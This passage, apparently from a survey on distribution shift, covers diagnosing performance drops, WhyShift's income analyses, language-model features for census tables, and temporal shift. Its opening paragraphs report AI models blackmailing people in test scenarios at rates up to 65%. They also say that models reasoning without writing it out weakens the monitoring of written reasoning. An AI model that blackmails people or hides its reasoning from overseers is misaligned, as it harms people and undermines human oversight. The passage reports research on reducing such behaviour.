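Training on cases like the test improved the test scores, but separate automated audits did not find less misbehaviour in general. The advice data resemble the test much less, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only explains what to do. Training on these data improved the test scores just as much with about 1/28 of the tokens, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. The quality of the explanations was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement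 of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

These results support the premise that more of the same data is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Refusing to blackmail someone in a thousand similar stories is consistent with both a general respect for people and a habit specific to such stories. Giving reasons probably helps because it distinguishes the two. The results count against the stronger claim that only interventions could correct a model, since the advice data are also static text. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though neither resembled the tests.

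It is less clear whether such successes are typical. Chen and colleagues' best methods carried over to a benchmark left out of development, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they targeted failures that existing benchmarks already measure well. By contrast, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary from inside Anthropic, not a measurement, but it concerns models with far more training data than any in the earlier experiments. It is more relevant to the causal confusion argument's conclusion, that behaviour under some shifts stays undetermined, than to any one of its premises.

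Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to tell whether it has learned a general principle or a narrow habit before a distribution shift exposes the difference. This method becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

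## Finding out what changed before choosing a remedy

People who use a model often learn of a distribution shift only when the model starts making more mistakes. Liu and colleagues recommend finding out what changed before trying a robust training method or adding data.

### Dividing a drop in performance into three parts

Cai and colleagues designed the attribution method behind WhyShift's figures for the common situation where a team has enough labelled target data to test its model but not to train a new one. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x in the source and target, respectively. The overall loss can rise because difficult inputs become more common, or because R_Q(x) is higher than R_P(x) for the same input.

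To separate the two, one has to compare R_P and R_Q on inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, in which the frequency of x is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

An input is common in S if it is common in both the source and the target, and absent if either lacks it. The increase in loss from source to target is then the sum of three differences:

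- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from moving to the shared inputs while keeping the source outcomes;
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], from changing the outcomes while keeping the shared inputs;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from moving to the target inputs while keeping the target outcomes.

Reweighting the existing records has the same effect as drawing records from S, which nobody can do. A domain classifier learns to tell source records from target records, using equal numbers of each. If π(x) is its estimate of the probability that a record with input x comes from the target, each source record gets the weight π(x) and each target record gets 1 − π(x). Records that could plausibly have come from the other domain therefore count most. No weight exceeds 1, so a few rare records are less likely to dominate the average than with the importance weights q(x)/p(x).

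Suppose a hospital with no patients over 64 trains a model, and another hospital adopts it. The numbers are invented:

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of target patients | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| π, probability of coming from the target | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model's error in the source | 10% | 20% | unknown |
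| Model's error in the target | 15% | 25% | 40% |

The error is 12.5% in the source and 30% in the target. The shared distribution divides the increase of 17.5 points as follows:

| What changes | Error | Increase | Action that Cai and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients to shared patients | 12.5% to 14% | 1.5 points | Reweight the source data |
| Source outcomes to target outcomes | 14% to 19% | 5 points | Label target data, or record a missing variable |
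| Shared patients to target patients | 19% to 30% | 11 points | Label the kinds of case that the source lacks |

Labelling records of older patients looks most promising here. Reweighting could do little, because the source has no older patients to give more weight to. Cai and colleagues add that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, so considering them together is often better.

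The method also works with other quantities in place of X. It can use a network's extracted features to measure whether those features keep the same relationship with the outcome, or Y itself to measure label shift.

### What the diagnosis suggested in practice

In the earlier employment example, where the data omitted education, the method attributed 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost between West Virginia and Maryland to outcome shift, with a standard error of about one point.

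Cai and colleagues also trained employment models on samples with too many young people and tested them on the general population:

| Training sample | Loss from moving to shared inputs | Loss from outcome shift | Loss from moving to target inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
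| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points | Reweight the sample | 69% to 80% |

Both remedies worked, but the second row shows that the diagnosis alone does not determine which to choose. The largest term in that row is a reason to collect new data. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the sample included people of all ages and the term that gives a reason to reweight was larger than in the other case. Someone who acted only on the largest term would have paid for an unnecessary survey.

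Reweighting also gained 11 points, although the total drop was only about 7.5 points. The decomposition measures where a particular model lost accuracy, not how much a better model could gain.

The most informative case is DANN on satellite images, where it was no more accurate on the target than ERM. For the ERM model, changes in the features accounted for all of the 7.4-point drop. For DANN, they accounted for only 1.7 points, but changes in the labels given those features accounted for 5.3 points, up from about zero with ERM. DANN had made the features match but made their relationship with the labels less stable, which is the danger that Zhao and colleagues' theory describes.

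Some changes in the inputs should be fixed with neither weights nor new labels. Suppose a hospital starts recording blood glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, so that a reading of 180 becomes 10, a value absent from the training data. The hospital only needs to convert the units, but following the decomposition would lead it to label more of these readings. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate faults of this kind from real changes in the population. They reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally made both estimates more accurate. The approach needs no current labels, which often arrive late or never.

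### Finding where outcomes differ

Knowing that most of a loss comes from outcome shift does not show which people it affects. Wang and colleagues, the team behind WhyShift, search for them in four steps:

1. Reweight the source and target records to the shared distribution.
2. Fit one model of the outcome to the source data and another to the target data.
3. Calculate how much the two models' predictions differ for each record.
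4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the inputs.

Each branch of the tree ends in a region with a simple description. For example, if the source model predicts a 70% chance of a high income for graduates in management and the target model predicts 30%, while their predictions for cleaners are 12% and 8%, the tree will separate the managers from the cleaners.

With few target labels, the target model will be inaccurate for some groups, and a tree fitted to find large differences may pick out the model's errors. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses statistical tests to reduce this risk. It first tests whether any subgroup suffered a large drop in performance, then whether a change in particular variables could account for the drops in all subgroups. It rules out an explanation only if the data contradict it, so a small sample may leave several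 candidates.

Wang and colleagues applied their search to the Californian income model, whose accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Using the tree, they found the largest differences among college-educated people in business, education and similar professional jobs. These jobs usually require good communication, and people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that language was the missing variable.

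The Census Bureau's survey already included a question about English proficiency, but the standard income dataset left out the answers. When the researchers added them and retrained the model on Californians, its accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 algorithms they tried, so the gain probably didn't depend on one model's settings.

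This is a large gain from one extra column, but it doesn't show that English proficiency explains the whole shift. The improved model still makes nearly twice as many mistakes in Puerto Rico as the rule that predicts a low income for everyone, which is right for 89% of people there. If income depended on the inputs, including English proficiency, in the same way in both places, a model trained on enough Californians should do at least as well as the rule. Either other missing variables matter too, or California has too few people like those in Puerto Rico for the model to learn from.

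English proficiency may also partly indicate where someone lives. Californians who speak little English may earn less because they arrived recently, while Puerto Ricans may earn less because the island's economy is weaker. The model would then predict better in Puerto Rico for a reason that may not hold elsewhere.

The same variable brought no significant improvement when Wang and colleagues tested the Californian models in South Dakota, as one would expect if a different variable is missing there. A team that uses a model in 50 states may therefore need several diagnoses, and some of the missing variables may be ones that no survey has recorded.

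Finer methods attribute a loss in performance to individual variables. Several of them need a known causal graph of how the variables affect one another, according to the survey in *ShapShift* (2026), although one needs only a division of the inputs into two sets. In the lecture *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), Namkoong calls the distinction between input and outcome shift "a bare minimum" and says that practical work needs more detailed guidance.

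### Using a small number of target labels

A region can also guide data collection. Wang and colleagues added 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the training data, drawing them either at random or only from the region that the tree had found. For five kinds of model, the records from the region helped more. Wang and colleagues describe this result as preliminary. The comparison also does not count the labelled records needed to find the region, so in practice a team would have to start with a random sample and then decide where to collect the rest.

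Target labels are also useful for choosing between models. For the same shift, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing settings using source data, including average accuracy and accuracy on the worst subgroup, and found little difference. Choosing settings by accuracy on target data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles, but did little for methods that rebalance groups. DRO's poor results on this shift were therefore partly due to tuning. However, a team with target data can also use it to tune ordinary models.

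Zeng and colleagues combined target labels with a large pretrained language model. They wrote out each census record in sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used the language model to turn the text into 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on the numbers from 20,000 source records. They used 32 labelled records from the target state to choose the settings and another 32 to fine-tune the network.

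They compared this with methods that use the ordinary table, in every pair of states where the best method led the next by more than one point of macro F1. The language-model approach came first in the following shares of these pairs:

| Task | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 32 target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

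Zeng and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge makes up for some of the missing variables, leaving a difference between states small enough to learn from a few examples. They did not test this explanation directly. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy, which could in principle supply missing information, helped the fine-tuned network on the insurance task but made it worse at predicting who had moved house.

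Fine-tuning helped most where outcome shift was strongest. On the insurance task, it raised macro F1 by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs of states, but by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest loss from outcome shift. Diagnosing the shift could therefore help an agency decide which states most need new labels, although fine-tuning worked without anyone identifying the missing variable.

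Part of the fine-tuned networks' advantage over ordinary methods may come from having more labels, since they used 64 target records and XGBoost used only 32. In a fairer test, Zeng and colleagues gave the same approach 64 records each time and used either all of them to choose settings or half of them to fine-tune. Fine-tuning was clearly better on two of the tasks but only marginally better for income.

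The 32 records used to choose settings were also split evenly between the two outcomes. In Puerto Rico, where only 11% of people have high incomes, a random sample would need about 145 labelled records to include 16 of them.

Adapting a model to one place can make it worse in another. *TRACE* (2026) considers a hospital that updates its model on new patients but must not lose accuracy on its existing ones. It gives an upper limit on the change in average loss for existing patients, with terms for overfitting, how much the model changed, and how far the new inputs are from the old. A large model-change term, for example, suggests gentler fine-tuning. In tests on artificial data and images, a score based on the model-change and input-distance terms correlated strongly with the actual loss of performance. However, the analysis assumes covariate shift, so it would not cover a new hospital that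 defines the disease differently.

### Modelling change over time

A team predicting next year's outcomes cannot collect target labels, but it may have records of how the data changed in the past. How useful those records are depends on whether past changes help predict future ones.

*Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) assumes that social and economic conditions change through many small random events, so the next change is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it. The paper studies long-term outcomes, such as how asylum seekers fare in the places where a government settles them. Researchers have long-term outcomes for an older group of arrivals, but so far only short-term outcomes for a newer group.

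The usual approach trains on the older group alone. Their alternative uses the older group to learn how background and short-term results together predict the long-term outcome. It applies this rule to the newer group, and then trains a model to predict the resulting estimates from background alone. Let V be the variance in the long-term outcome that background leaves unexplained, and V′ the variance that remains once short-term results are also known. If κ₁ is the strength of the shift between the two groups and κ₂ that of the shift from the newer group to the present, the expected squared errors with plentiful data are approximately

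usual approach: κ₁ · V + κ₂ · V,
alternative: κ₁ · V′ + κ₂ · V.

If the two shifts are equally strong and V′ is a quarter of V, the alternative reduces the error by 37.5%. If short-term results carry no extra information, V′ equals V and the two approaches do equally well. Bansak and colleagues found that the alternative had substantially lower errors on data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands and about early childhood education in the United States.

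In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) instead assume that changes can follow a pattern. They pretrained a tabular foundation model on millions of artificial datasets. A random causal model generates each dataset, and a second causal model gradually changes the strength of some of the first model's links over time. Given a real dataset with dates, the foundation model looks for similar changes and extends them into later periods.

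This method combines pretraining with a modeling assumption by building the assumption into the artificial pretraining data. Its accuracy averaged 74.4% over 18 datasets, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternatives. Eight of these datasets were also artificial, and all were fairly small, so the gain may differ on large commercial datasets. The method also cannot anticipate a sudden event that earlier data give no hint of, such as the arrival of COVID-19.

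Training on more of the newest data can also help. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that setting aside the latest records for validation, a common precaution, often made neural networks perform worse on later data. Choosing validation records at random improved performance because more of the recent records went into training, but it made results less stable. Cai and Ye therefore designed a different split by date that performed about as well and was more stable. They then added a representation of time that lets a model learn trends and seasonal cycles, which improved results further.

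This result depends on recent records being more informative than old ones. So does Rubachev and colleagues' finding that validation data from near the target become valuable in very large datasets, though the two results seem to conflict. When recent records are scarce, a team has to decide whether to use them for training or for choosing settings, and it can test both options on past years.

### What a diagnosis costs

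The decomposition needs labelled target records, often more than adaptation does. If a model is right for 61 of 100 people in the target, the standard error of its accuracy is about five percentage points, nearly as large as the loss from outcome shift in Maryland. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,400 people. Reweighting to the shared distribution lowers precision further. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues' networks improved with a few dozen labels.

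Shared inputs are also harder to find when there are many variables. In the earlier example of importance weighting, ten independent traits each fall from 80% prevalence in the source to 20% in the target. In the shared distribution, 93% of the weight belongs to people with four to six of the traits, who make up only 12% of each population. The method could measure outcome shift precisely for this minority and still give no information about most people. Namkoong acknowledges in his lecture that the shared inputs are hard to interpret in high dimensions, and Cai and colleagues note that the decomposition is invalid if the source and target share no inputs.

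Some diagnosis is possible without target data. *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts* (Liu, 2025) describes two methods. The first fits a decision tree to a model's losses on the source data to find the groups on which it performs badly. The second finds the smallest change in the data that would raise the error to a chosen level. Applied to an income model, the second method showed that predictions were most sensitive to the racial category "American Indian". Training the model to withstand changes in that one feature raised accuracy for the racial group with the lowest accuracy, while a model trained to withstand changes in every feature did less well. Such methods find a model's weaknesses before they cause harm, but they do not show which changes will occur.

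The evidence that diagnosis leads to better choices is still limited. Cai and colleagues created the shifts in the employment examples themselves, so they knew what the method ought to find. The Puerto Rican case is a natural shift, but the people who linked professional jobs to language already knew that Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. An analyst without that knowledge might have guessed the wrong cause from the same tree.

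Diagnosis is most clearly worthwhile when some possible remedies take much more work than others. English proficiency was already in the Census Bureau's database, whereas a new survey of Puerto Rico could have taken months. When labeling is most of the effort, a fair test would give two teams the same number of labeled target records and let only one of them use some for diagnosis. None of these case studies does that. The comparison of random and targeted records comes closest, but it leaves out the labels the researchers needed to find the region.
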